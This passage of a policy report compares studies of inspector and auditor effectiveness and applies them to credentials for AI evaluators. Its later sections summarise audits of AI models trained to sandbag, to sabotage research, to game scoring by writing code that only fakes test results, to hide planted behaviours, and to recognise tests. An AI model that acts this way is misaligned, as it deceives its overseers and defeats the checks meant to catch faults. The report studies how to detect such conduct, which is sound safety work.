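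The sizes of these effects are somewhat doubtful, though their directions are more believable. A course can lower a probability by 33 percentage points only if the probability was at least 33 percent to begin with, and the draft switches between percent and percentage points when describing differences between investigators.

In their draft, Macher and colleagues find large differences between individual investigators, as Feinstein did among NRC inspectors. About 18 percent of the investigators they could compare differed significantly from the average, and the one most likely to find grounds for official action was 44 percentage points above it. Macher and colleagues doubt that money explains this, since all FDA investigators have nearly the same pay and career incentives. They think differences in ability and knowledge are a more likely explanation, but differences in strictness would produce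 the same pattern.

Training may also help by keeping inspectors in their jobs. GAO reports that since November 2021 the FDA has generally lost drug investigators faster than it has hired them. As a result, many of its investigators are relatively inexperienced. The FDA lists insufficient training among the reasons investigators leave, along with travel, pay and workload.

### Inspectors who return to the same site

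*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) linked FDA inspections of medical device plants over seven years to later product recalls. The study is especially useful because recalls don't depend on what inspectors wrote down. Ball argues in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that recalls are also hard to manipulate, whereas a fall in violations may only mean that a plant has improved.

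The recall rate was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third. Good inspection results usually predicted fewer recalls, but they were unreliable when the investigator already knew the plant.

The order of visits also mattered. The study's online appendix separates investigators who inspected a plant twice in a row from those who returned after a colleague had inspected it. Each consecutive visit was associated with a recall rate about 22 percent higher, and each return after a colleague's visit with a rate about 40 percent lower. This suggests that knowing the plant is not in itself the problem. An investigator who knows the plant but has been away may do better than either a newcomer or someone who inspects it every time.

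General experience made almost no difference. Investigators had done an average of about 23 inspections at other plants, and those who had done more were no better at preventing recalls. This is consistent with the drug-plant study, because a busy investigator could find more grounds for action without affecting recalls years later. *How Scheduling Biases Quality Assessment*, a study of food-safety inspections, also found almost no correlation between experience and violations (−0.05), but that figure isn't adjusted for differences between the sites.

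Several things could produce the device result without any loss of attention:

- The FDA might send the same person back to troubled plants. However, a plant's previous inspection result did not predict how well its next investigator would know it, and the pattern also held for routine inspections alone.
- Plants that make the riskiest devices did tend to get investigators who knew them. The researchers allowed for the type of device, though perhaps not completely.
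- An inspection can itself lead to a recall, so an investigator who knows a plant well might cause recalls by finding more. But the gap between an inspection and a recall averaged nearly 900 days, which makes this unlikely to be the main explanation.

The figure for third visits also rests on little data. The 4,767 inspections included 1,285 second visits but only 171 third ones.

Investigators who returned to a plant were no less likely than newcomers to call for official action. If standards at those plants had slipped, as Siemsen suspects, the investigators apparently missed the change. According to DOTmed's *New study reveals medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent. That estimate assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls.

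Restaurant inspections show a similar pattern with a simpler measure. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) examined Florida records from 2003 to 2010 and found that, in the raw data, inspectors new to a restaurant recorded 27 percent more violations than inspectors who had been there before. After Jin and Lee adjusted for differences in what individual inspectors care about, a new inspector recorded 13 to 18 percent more than the previous inspector would have on a second visit. The gap was larger when the previous inspector had visited more often.

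Part of the raw gap arose because restaurants learned what their usual inspector cared about and fixed those things, so an inspector with different priorities found more. The rest probably came from inspectors paying closer attention on a first visit. Familiarity had a much smaller effect among factory auditors, perhaps because they usually worked in pairs and a returning auditor often came with someone new.

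### Certified auditors who reported false readings

The strongest study of any inspectors outside the nuclear industry took place in Gujarat, in western India, where heavily polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a randomised trial there with the state regulator. Normally a plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a different system, which had four parts:

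- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

All the auditors already held a certificate, and the formal requirements were fairly demanding. Each team had four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two of them needed a year's experience in environmental management. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports.

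| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 83% | 68% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors often seem to have invented a figure a little below the limit. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken the measurements.

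In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. For the same firm, the share of readings reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at the reformed plants. A firm could have sent a better team to those plants, but every team held the certificate. The main limit on what these auditors reported was therefore their incentives, not their competence.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how much incompetence could have mattered. The reform removed 24 of the 29 percentage points of false compliance, so lack of skill can account for at most the remaining 5. Some of those 5 points were probably due to dishonesty, because auditors at reformed plants continued to report too many readings just below the limit. But the estimate covers only errors in the plants' favour, so an unskilled auditor whose readings were too high as often as too low would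 barely affect it.

The trial had no uncertified auditors for comparison, and they might have done worse than certified ones even under the reformed system, so it does not show that certificates are useless. The task also required little detection. Auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants at known places with standard equipment, whereas a nuclear inspector must first work out where to look.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four parts because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every reformed plant got it at the same time. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Random assignment, for example, does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

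About 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, but the share was similar in both groups, and adjusting for it did not change the main results. The ordinary plants that the engineers re-checked were not a random sample, because the researchers favoured plants whose auditors worked under both systems.

More honest reports also led plants to pollute less. Average emissions at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cuts in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The auditors' reported readings then gradually fell as well, because better inspection had left less pollution to find.

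India adopted national rules for environmental audits on 29 August 2025. The rules combine certification with random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and weak transparency could undermine auditors' credibility.

The rules could allow a good test of certification. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) explains that auditors can be certified either by examination or by a review of their qualifications and experience. If auditors from both groups are randomly assigned to plants, researchers could compare their reports without worrying that one group had dirtier plants. They would still need to repeat some measurements to know whose reports were right.

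### Comparing the effects

Four of the factors can go on a common scale, the change in the number of violations that inspectors recorded.

| Factor | Comparison | Violations recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One more course (factory auditors) | +2% |
| Experience | Seven years instead of two (factory auditors) | +9% |
| Fresh eyes | Nobody on the team has been there before (factory auditors) | +4% |
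| Fresh eyes | New inspector (restaurants) | +13% to +18% |
| Independence | Buyer pays instead of supplier (factory auditors) | +9% |
| Independence | All four reforms (Gujarat) | +88% |

The Gujarat figure comes from the share of readings that auditors reported as above the limit, which rose from 17 to 32 percent. The figure is so large partly because the ordinary system was so bad. The factory auditors, by contrast, all worked for one international company with a reputation to protect, and who paid for their audits had no more effect than five years' experience.

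How the factors compare depends on the size of the change considered in each. Factory audit teams typically differed by about 1.7 courses, which would change the number of violations by nearly 4 percent, about as much as a returning auditor does. Seven extra courses would raise the number by 16 percent, but hardly any teams differed by that much. The drug-plant and device results can't be compared on this scale because they measure official action and recalls.

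### What carries over to nuclear inspectors

The NRC has little to gain from changing who pays its inspectors, because they draw government salaries and plants cannot choose or dismiss them. The Gujarat result applies better to ultrasonic examiners, who work for plants and contractors. Performance demonstration tests their skill but not what they choose to report at work. Re-examining a random sample of the welds they passed would give them less reason to leave out doubtful signals, although it would expose more workers to radiation.

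Unannounced re-checks could also work for government inspectors. If a second NRC inspector independently repeated a random sample of inspections, the agency could estimate detection rates by comparing the two lists of findings, and inspectors would have a reason not to skip rooms. This would work best for lasting faults, such as damaged insulation or a missing acceptance criterion. Repeating a fifth of the inspections planned for a two-reactor site would take about 250 hours a year. That is a lot for an agency that is cutting inspections, but a smaller sample would still be informative.

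Familiarity probably affects resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the same direction as the inspectors in these studies, but not to the same degree. A restaurant inspector or FDA investigator visits briefly and may not return for a year or more, while a resident is at the plant every working day and so has more chance both to learn about it and to stop questioning it. Plant managers also learn what the resident tends to check.

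This is a reason to worry about the NRC's plan to give residents more of the specialists' work, since each plant would then see fewer outsiders. The device study suggests an inexpensive precaution, which is for residents at neighbouring plants to swap places for a few weeks each year. Each plant would get inspectors who were new to it, and its own residents would come back after a break. The NRC could also check whether the visitors found lasting faults that the residents had missed.

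Recent practice may well matter for nuclear specialists too. In the drug-plant study, experience from inspections more than a year earlier no longer helped, which makes the NRC's minimum of one cybersecurity inspection in three years look very low. Less frequent engineering inspections will also give specialists fewer chances to practise. This matters less for residents' ordinary work, because they inspect constantly, but it could affect how well they inspect the subjects they are taking over, if each comes up rarely.

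Teams that included women recorded more violations, but this result is less likely to apply to nuclear inspection. If the main reason was that female workers confided in female auditors, the effect would be smaller at a nuclear plant, where much of the evidence is in equipment and documents.

The benefit of specific training probably carries over to nuclear inspection. The sterilisation course appeared to make FDA investigators more likely to act, and reviews of missed problems at nuclear plants also pointed to gaps in narrow subjects such as boric acid corrosion. But the other drug courses show that the total number of findings is a poor test of whether a course worked. The NRC would learn more by checking whether inspectors who take a course on corrosion under insulation then find more corroded pipes and raise fewer false alarms about harmless dents.

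## What the evidence implies for credentials for AI evaluators

Researchers can test AI evaluators on known faults far more easily than the NRC could test its inspectors. They can train a fault into a model, give copies to several auditors and count how many find it. In tests since 2025, success depended heavily on the auditors' tools and on how the fault was hidden.

Existing certificates for AI auditors mostly test knowledge. Judging by the nuclear evidence, they may well set a useful minimum standard but probably won't help evaluators catch many more faults. Regularly testing evaluators on planted faults is more likely to help with that.

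### What AI evaluators do

Much of an evaluator's work is measuring what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union for outside evaluators, sets out the steps. The evaluator decides why the test is needed and which ability to measure, then chooses the questions. The questions should be hard enough to separate the best models, and preferably private, because a model trained on them will score too well. The evaluator then decides how to prompt the model and score its answers, writes the code, runs the test and checks it for errors. If software grades the answers, someone should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

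Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, is the step most like an inspector's search for a deficiency. A model may refuse a task, misunderstand it, or do badly because the prompt suits a different model. An evaluator who stops at that result will report that the model lacks an ability it has.

The guide does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards (red-teaming), tests of AI agents, or measurements of how a model tends to behave. Those measurements include alignment audits, in which the auditor looks for behaviour that the developer did not intend and the model may hide. These audits are the closest AI equivalent of a nuclear inspection, because the auditor does not know whether anything is wrong or what it might be.

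Some audits would cover the company too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to use confidential information to check companies' claims about misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Hardly anyone is expert in all of these, so they propose a lead auditor who brings in specialists. The job of "AI auditor" is therefore at least as broad as that of "nuclear inspector", which the NRC splits into separate qualifications.

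### Who is asking for qualified evaluators

In December 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They committed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That wording does not require the auditor to have any qualification. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

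The companies had four weeks to hire someone, so new credentials will come too late to affect whom they hire first. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat is also a reason to worry about what the auditor will report, whether or not the auditor is certified.

The UK is moving more slowly. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because technical standards for processes and firms were still immature. The UK's AI assurance industry, which checks whether AI systems are safe and work as intended, employed an estimated 12,500 people, and its firms reported trouble finding staff with the right mix of skills.

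In June 2026 the UK government set up a consortium to lay the foundations for an AI assurance profession. It will run for an initial year under BCS, a professional body for IT, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The first-year plan in BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* includes a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow the code. The consortium will consider whether the profession should certify its members or only register them, so a UK certificate is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

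The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three reasons for AI companies to use outside evaluators: to confirm safety claims, to add independent methods and to supplement the company's expertise. A company that wants to supplement its expertise needs evaluators who know something its own staff do not, and a general certificate is unlikely to show that.

### What the credentials test

ISACA, a professional association for auditors of information systems, offers the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, the exam has 90 questions, of which 33 percent cover governance and risk, 46 percent AI operations, and 21 percent (about 19 questions) auditing tools and techniques. Check Point's *ISACA AAIA*, a course description from a cybersecurity company that sells training, adds that the questions are multiple choice, that candidates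 have 150 minutes, and that they must already hold an audit credential. Candidates can choose how to prepare, so the certificate mainly shows what they know rather than which courses they took.

Candidates for the certificate must learn about data management, testing methods, security threats and sampling, all of which an auditor may need when reviewing a bank's or a hospital's AI systems. When ISACA launched the certificate, it said that auditors could use it to "demonstrate their expertise". But a multiple-choice exam cannot show that a candidate would find a hidden fault in a model, just as an NRC oral board cannot show that an inspector would find one in a plant.

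Certificates can also cover organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages its AI systems, and UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for the bodies that certify companies against it. Accreditation should make those bodies more consistent, but a company can manage its AI systems in an orderly way and still have a model with a hidden fault.

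Brundage and colleagues propose a more specialised scheme. A basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements would cover subjects such as alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without accreditation could still help with audits in limited roles.

| Credential | What it covers | What it tests | Is detection tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA's AAIA | Individual auditors | Knowledge | No |
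| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's management of AI | Procedures | No |
| Planned UK register | Individual professionals | Adherence to a code of ethics; skills still to be defined | Undecided |
| Scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Individuals and firms | Basic competence and specialist expertise | Not specified |

In 2025 the UK government found it hard to judge the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance, and noted that no UKAS-accredited body issued any of them. Their quality would have been easier to judge if the issuers had published evidence that certificate holders catch more faults.

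### Planted-fault audits by people

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. This shows that people can find a concealed fault, but four teams and one model are too few to measure how much skill matters.

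The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A "red team" prepared five models. Some were sandbagging, which means they deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could. Sandbagging could make a dangerous model look harmless. The other models did not sandbag but had odd behaviours meant to confuse the auditors. A "blue team" of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

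| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Methods allowed | Reading transcripts, trying prompts, examining internal activity | Also training the models |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the team caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. It was right about one model in five, while tossing a coin for each would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. A test that counted only detections would have made the team look mediocre, although it could not tell sandbagging models from honest ones.

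Another exercise with five models went much better. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. But those three had not been trained to hide what they did. The two exercises also used different tools and people, so concealment may explain only part of the difference in results.

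### Audits by AI agents

A human team can audit a model with a planted behaviour only once, because afterwards its members know what was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead, so they could repeat the same audit with different tools. They planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. One copy flattered users, another subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

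The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. This made four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Audits that found the behaviour |
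|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Software that generates varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent of audits of the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

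These success rates are generous in that the agent could make ten guesses about each model, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. Wrong guesses didn't count against it, but a real auditor who reported nine imaginary faults for each real one would waste a lot of the developer's time.

In the newest comparison, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), AI auditors and people looked for sabotage in 22 records of AI research projects, rather than in models. The people carried out 104 audits with help from an AI. The scores below give half credit for a partly identified form of sabotage. The last column shows how well auditors' suspicions separated sabotaged projects from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

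| Auditor | Identification score | Full identifications only | Separating sabotaged from honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 21.9% | 17.4% | 0.588 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.6% | 25.8% | 0.743 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.1% | 31.8% | 0.731 |

The people had reports from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they might have done better with a stronger helper. The records also came from only ten experiments, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, people with AI help did poorly, and two newer AI models working alone did better. A certificate that tests only what a person can do alone would be weak evidence of how well that person and an AI will audit together.

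### Skill, tools, time or access

Tools clearly matter, because Sheshadri and colleagues changed the tools and kept the auditor the same. Tools also helped human auditors in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), where 71 people tried to make an AI system fail. On average, 4.0 percent of their attempts succeeded without AI assistance and 14.2 percent with it.

But only 30 of the 71 auditors did better with assistance. Six did worse, and 35 never succeeded with or without it. The other 36 averaged success rates of about 8 percent without assistance and 28 percent with it. The auditors seem to differ greatly in skill, though some of the 35 may have been unlucky. If all 71 were equally skilled and made ten attempts under each condition, about 10 would have failed every attempt by chance. With five attempts under each condition, about 27 would have.

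Skill also affects whether an auditor benefits from a good tool. In AuditBench, the agent could make a model continue a piece of text without the usual conversation format, which often exposed the hidden behaviour. The agent never used this tool in two-thirds of the audits where it was available. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it software that applied the method automatically and varied the text, success rose from about 35 to 58 percent. Good training might similarly help a person who does not know when to use a tool or gives up after one attempt.

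Failures to interpret evidence were harder to fix. One hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely produced the expected test results. A tool that reads a model's internal activity showed signs related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not form the right hypothesis. Resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had a similar problem with the rust in the filters.

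Access seems to help in some cases. Once the team in the sandbagging exercise could train the models itself, it found one it had missed, though this evidence is weakened by the fact that the team was also looking at the same five models for a second time. In AuditBench, tools that needed access to a model's internals did worse on average than the best tools that didn't. An auditor needs enough access to use the right method, but more access does not guarantee a better audit.

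The effect of time is the least clear. The blue team did slightly better in the second phase with half the hours, but its methods had changed. Sheshadri and colleagues gave every audit the same budget. Researchers could give similar teams one, two or four weeks with the same models to learn whether an audit that misses a fault in a week usually needs more time or a different approach.

None of these results compares certified with uncertified auditors, so they cannot show whether a credential makes any difference. They do suggest that training for one should teach auditors to use tools persistently, form hypotheses from odd evidence, and avoid reporting problems in sound models.

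### How well the nuclear lessons transfer

The most encouraging nuclear evidence comes from ultrasonic examiners, whose detection appears to have improved after the industry adopted blind tests. AI evaluators might improve in the same way if several conditions hold.

It is easier to test AI evaluators on known faults than to test ultrasonic examiners, who need expensive pieces of cracked pipe. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 model organisms (AI models that researchers have given a fault in order to study it), each with a planted bias. The audits found the bias more often in models whose output stated it more often, with a strong correlation of 0.79. So whoever builds the test models also sets the difficulty of the test, perhaps unintentionally.

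A pass could be almost meaningless if the difficulty of the test varies. If passing requires finding at least 5 of 10 planted faults, an evaluator with the average success rate for AuditBench's easiest models would have about a 65 percent chance of passing. The same evaluator would have a 5 percent chance at the average rate for the hardest models. A fair test needs a fixed mix of difficulties, and even then luck will decide many results if the test is as short as the one for ultrasonic examiners.

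Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training can leave traces that make a planted fault easier to find than one that emerged gradually. Taylor and colleagues say that their models, which were trained directly to sandbag, could be harder to detect than models that learned to do so by accident. Auditors will need to find more natural faults for comparison before anyone can know which effect is larger.

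An evaluator who clears a real model may never learn about a fault it had, just as an ultrasonic examiner rarely sees inside a weld that passed. If organisers plant the faults, they can reveal them afterwards. The evaluator can then work out which clue they overlooked and try again on a new model. This feedback is probably the strongest reason to expect AI evaluators to benefit from practice.

A credential cannot give an evaluator enough time or access. Region II's resident inspectors had about a fifth of the planned hours for cask inspections, and the certificate alone would not have given them more. AI evaluators also depend on what a company will show them. The UK government reports that assurance firms often struggle to get information because their clients worry about commercial secrets or do not know what to share. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that the access an evaluator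 gets shapes the whole method.

A credential might help a little if it includes vetting, because companies could then trust the holder with more access. Brundage and colleagues also suggest placing auditors permanently inside AI companies, citing American nuclear plants as a precedent. These auditors would see much more than visiting auditors, but they would need regular replacement or outside help if familiarity made them less attentive, as it seems to have done with restaurant and medical device inspectors.

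Keeping knowledge current will be harder for AI evaluators than for nuclear inspectors, because nuclear plants change slowly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model and the software around it. Auditing methods change nearly as fast. By November 2026, a person who had qualified early that year by auditing models with the tools in AuditBench might have been less useful than a newer AI auditor.

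A certificate that stays valid for years would be a poor guide to current skill. General knowledge of statistics and test design should stay useful longer. An evaluator who understands why a small sample is unreliable will not need to relearn it when the next model comes out.

Unlike pipes, AI models often recognise when they are being tested, and some might act differently as a result. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites earlier work in which models compared audits by the Petri program with matched records of real use and rated the audit less realistic 95 percent of the time. The study's new techniques reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, as audits were rated more realistic in 28 percent of the comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

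A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, but the auditor cannot assume it will. Experience of inspecting pipes or factories offers little help with this problem. Evaluators need more realistic test conditions and methods that do not rely on the model's cooperation, and both are still research problems. Until researchers solve them, training and certification can cover only existing methods.

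### The case for credentials

The simplest argument for a credential is that it sets a minimum standard. Companies are about to hire auditors for a job with no agreed entry requirements, and someone who has never heard of elicitation could easily report that a dangerous model is harmless. A knowledge exam would exclude some of these people. Large AI companies, such as the six in the White House agreement, can probably judge applicants' basic knowledge already and may learn little from a certificate. A hospital or small firm that wants its AI system checked and has no specialists of its own would learn more from one.

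Credentials could also make auditors accountable, since an auditor who does careless work could lose the right to practise. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with this power, modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors. But the regulator in Gujarat could already strike off pollution auditors who filed false reports, and many still filed them. The threat works only if someone checks the auditors' work, and Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. That would do more for accountability than the credential itself.

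They also suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would reveal arbitrary judgements, but not mistakes the auditors share. A regulator that rewarded agreement alone might teach auditors to miss the same faults.

The third argument for credentials is public trust. In announcing the UK consortium, BCS's chief executive said that professional standards give people confidence in those who make critical decisions about technology. They probably do, but that confidence is valuable only if it is deserved, and the public cannot see whether certified auditors find more faults than uncertified ones. Publishing how well auditors detect planted faults would give people a better reason to trust them.

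### The case against credentials

Credentials require money and time. The UK government notes that certifying cybersecurity products under one international scheme took six months to a year on average, and that many firms opted out because of the price. This is a good argument against certifying every audit process, but a weaker one against certifying people. A 150-minute exam takes much less time and money, and so does a test on finding faults planted in models, if many candidates can use the same models before the answers leak.

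A strict requirement could also shut out good evaluators. NRC managers found it hard to replace inspectors of uranium accounts because qualifying could take more than two years. In AI, many people with the right skills are academics who might do only a few audits a year and would not spend months qualifying. Brundage and colleagues propose letting unaccredited people do technical work under an accredited auditor and offering academics extra training. That answers much of the objection, as long as the accredited auditor knows enough to recognise when the specialist has found a problem.

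The most serious objection to credentials is that they could give false assurance. A company could hire a certified auditor, give that person little time and access, and then tell its board or customers that a qualified expert had found no problems. People who rely on the report might take more risks than they would have without it. The certificates that ultrasonic examiners held in the 1985 trial carried the same risk of false assurance.

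Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state how much the auditor could see and how much confidence the findings deserve. This would stop a brief review from passing as a thorough one. Readers still would not know how often the auditor misses faults even with full access. For that, the report would need to give the auditor's recent results on planted faults similar to those the auditor was looking for.

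### A knowledge certificate or a repeated test

The two kinds of credential would improve different things, and there is a place for both.

| | Knowledge certificate | Repeated test on planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| What a pass shows | The holder knows the methods and rules | The holder could find faults of these kinds with these tools |
| Likely to improve | Choice of tests, record-keeping and clear reports | Use of tools, interpretation of clues and the number of false alarms |
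| Unlikely to improve | Detection of unfamiliar faults | Review of a company's security and management |
| When it loses value | Rules or methods change | Models or tools change, or candidates learn the answers |

Much of an outside auditor's work is reading documents, interviewing staff and checking whether a company follows its own safety policy. A knowledge exam is a reasonable test for these tasks. It is a poor test for people who report that a model has no hidden faults, so they are the ones who should have to pass a test of finding planted faults.

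Such a test should copy three features of performance demonstration. It should include models without faults and limit how many of them a candidate can wrongly flag. It should be blind and use new models each time, because published ones like AuditBench's are suitable only for practice. And it should qualify the person, tools and procedure together, so if an evaluator relies on an AI agent to find most of the faults, a pass should lapse when the agent changes.

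Passing would still not guarantee good work on the job, because candidates may look harder during a test than they do after examining dozens of apparently normal models in a year. To address this, an employer or regulator could occasionally mix test models in with real ones, without telling the evaluator which were which. That would be difficult with a company's newest model, but fairly easy for a firm that audits many smaller ones.

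A trial could show whether either credential is worth having. Researchers could give a few hundred evaluators a blind test, randomly assign some to study for a knowledge certificate and others to practise on planted faults with feedback, and then test everyone on new models. Both groups should have the same tools and the same number of hours. If those studying for the certificate improved little, it could still serve as a minimum standard, but nobody should present it as evidence of skill at finding faults. The UK consortium would be well placed to arrange this because its members include the national measurement laboratory and it has to advise on certification within its first year.
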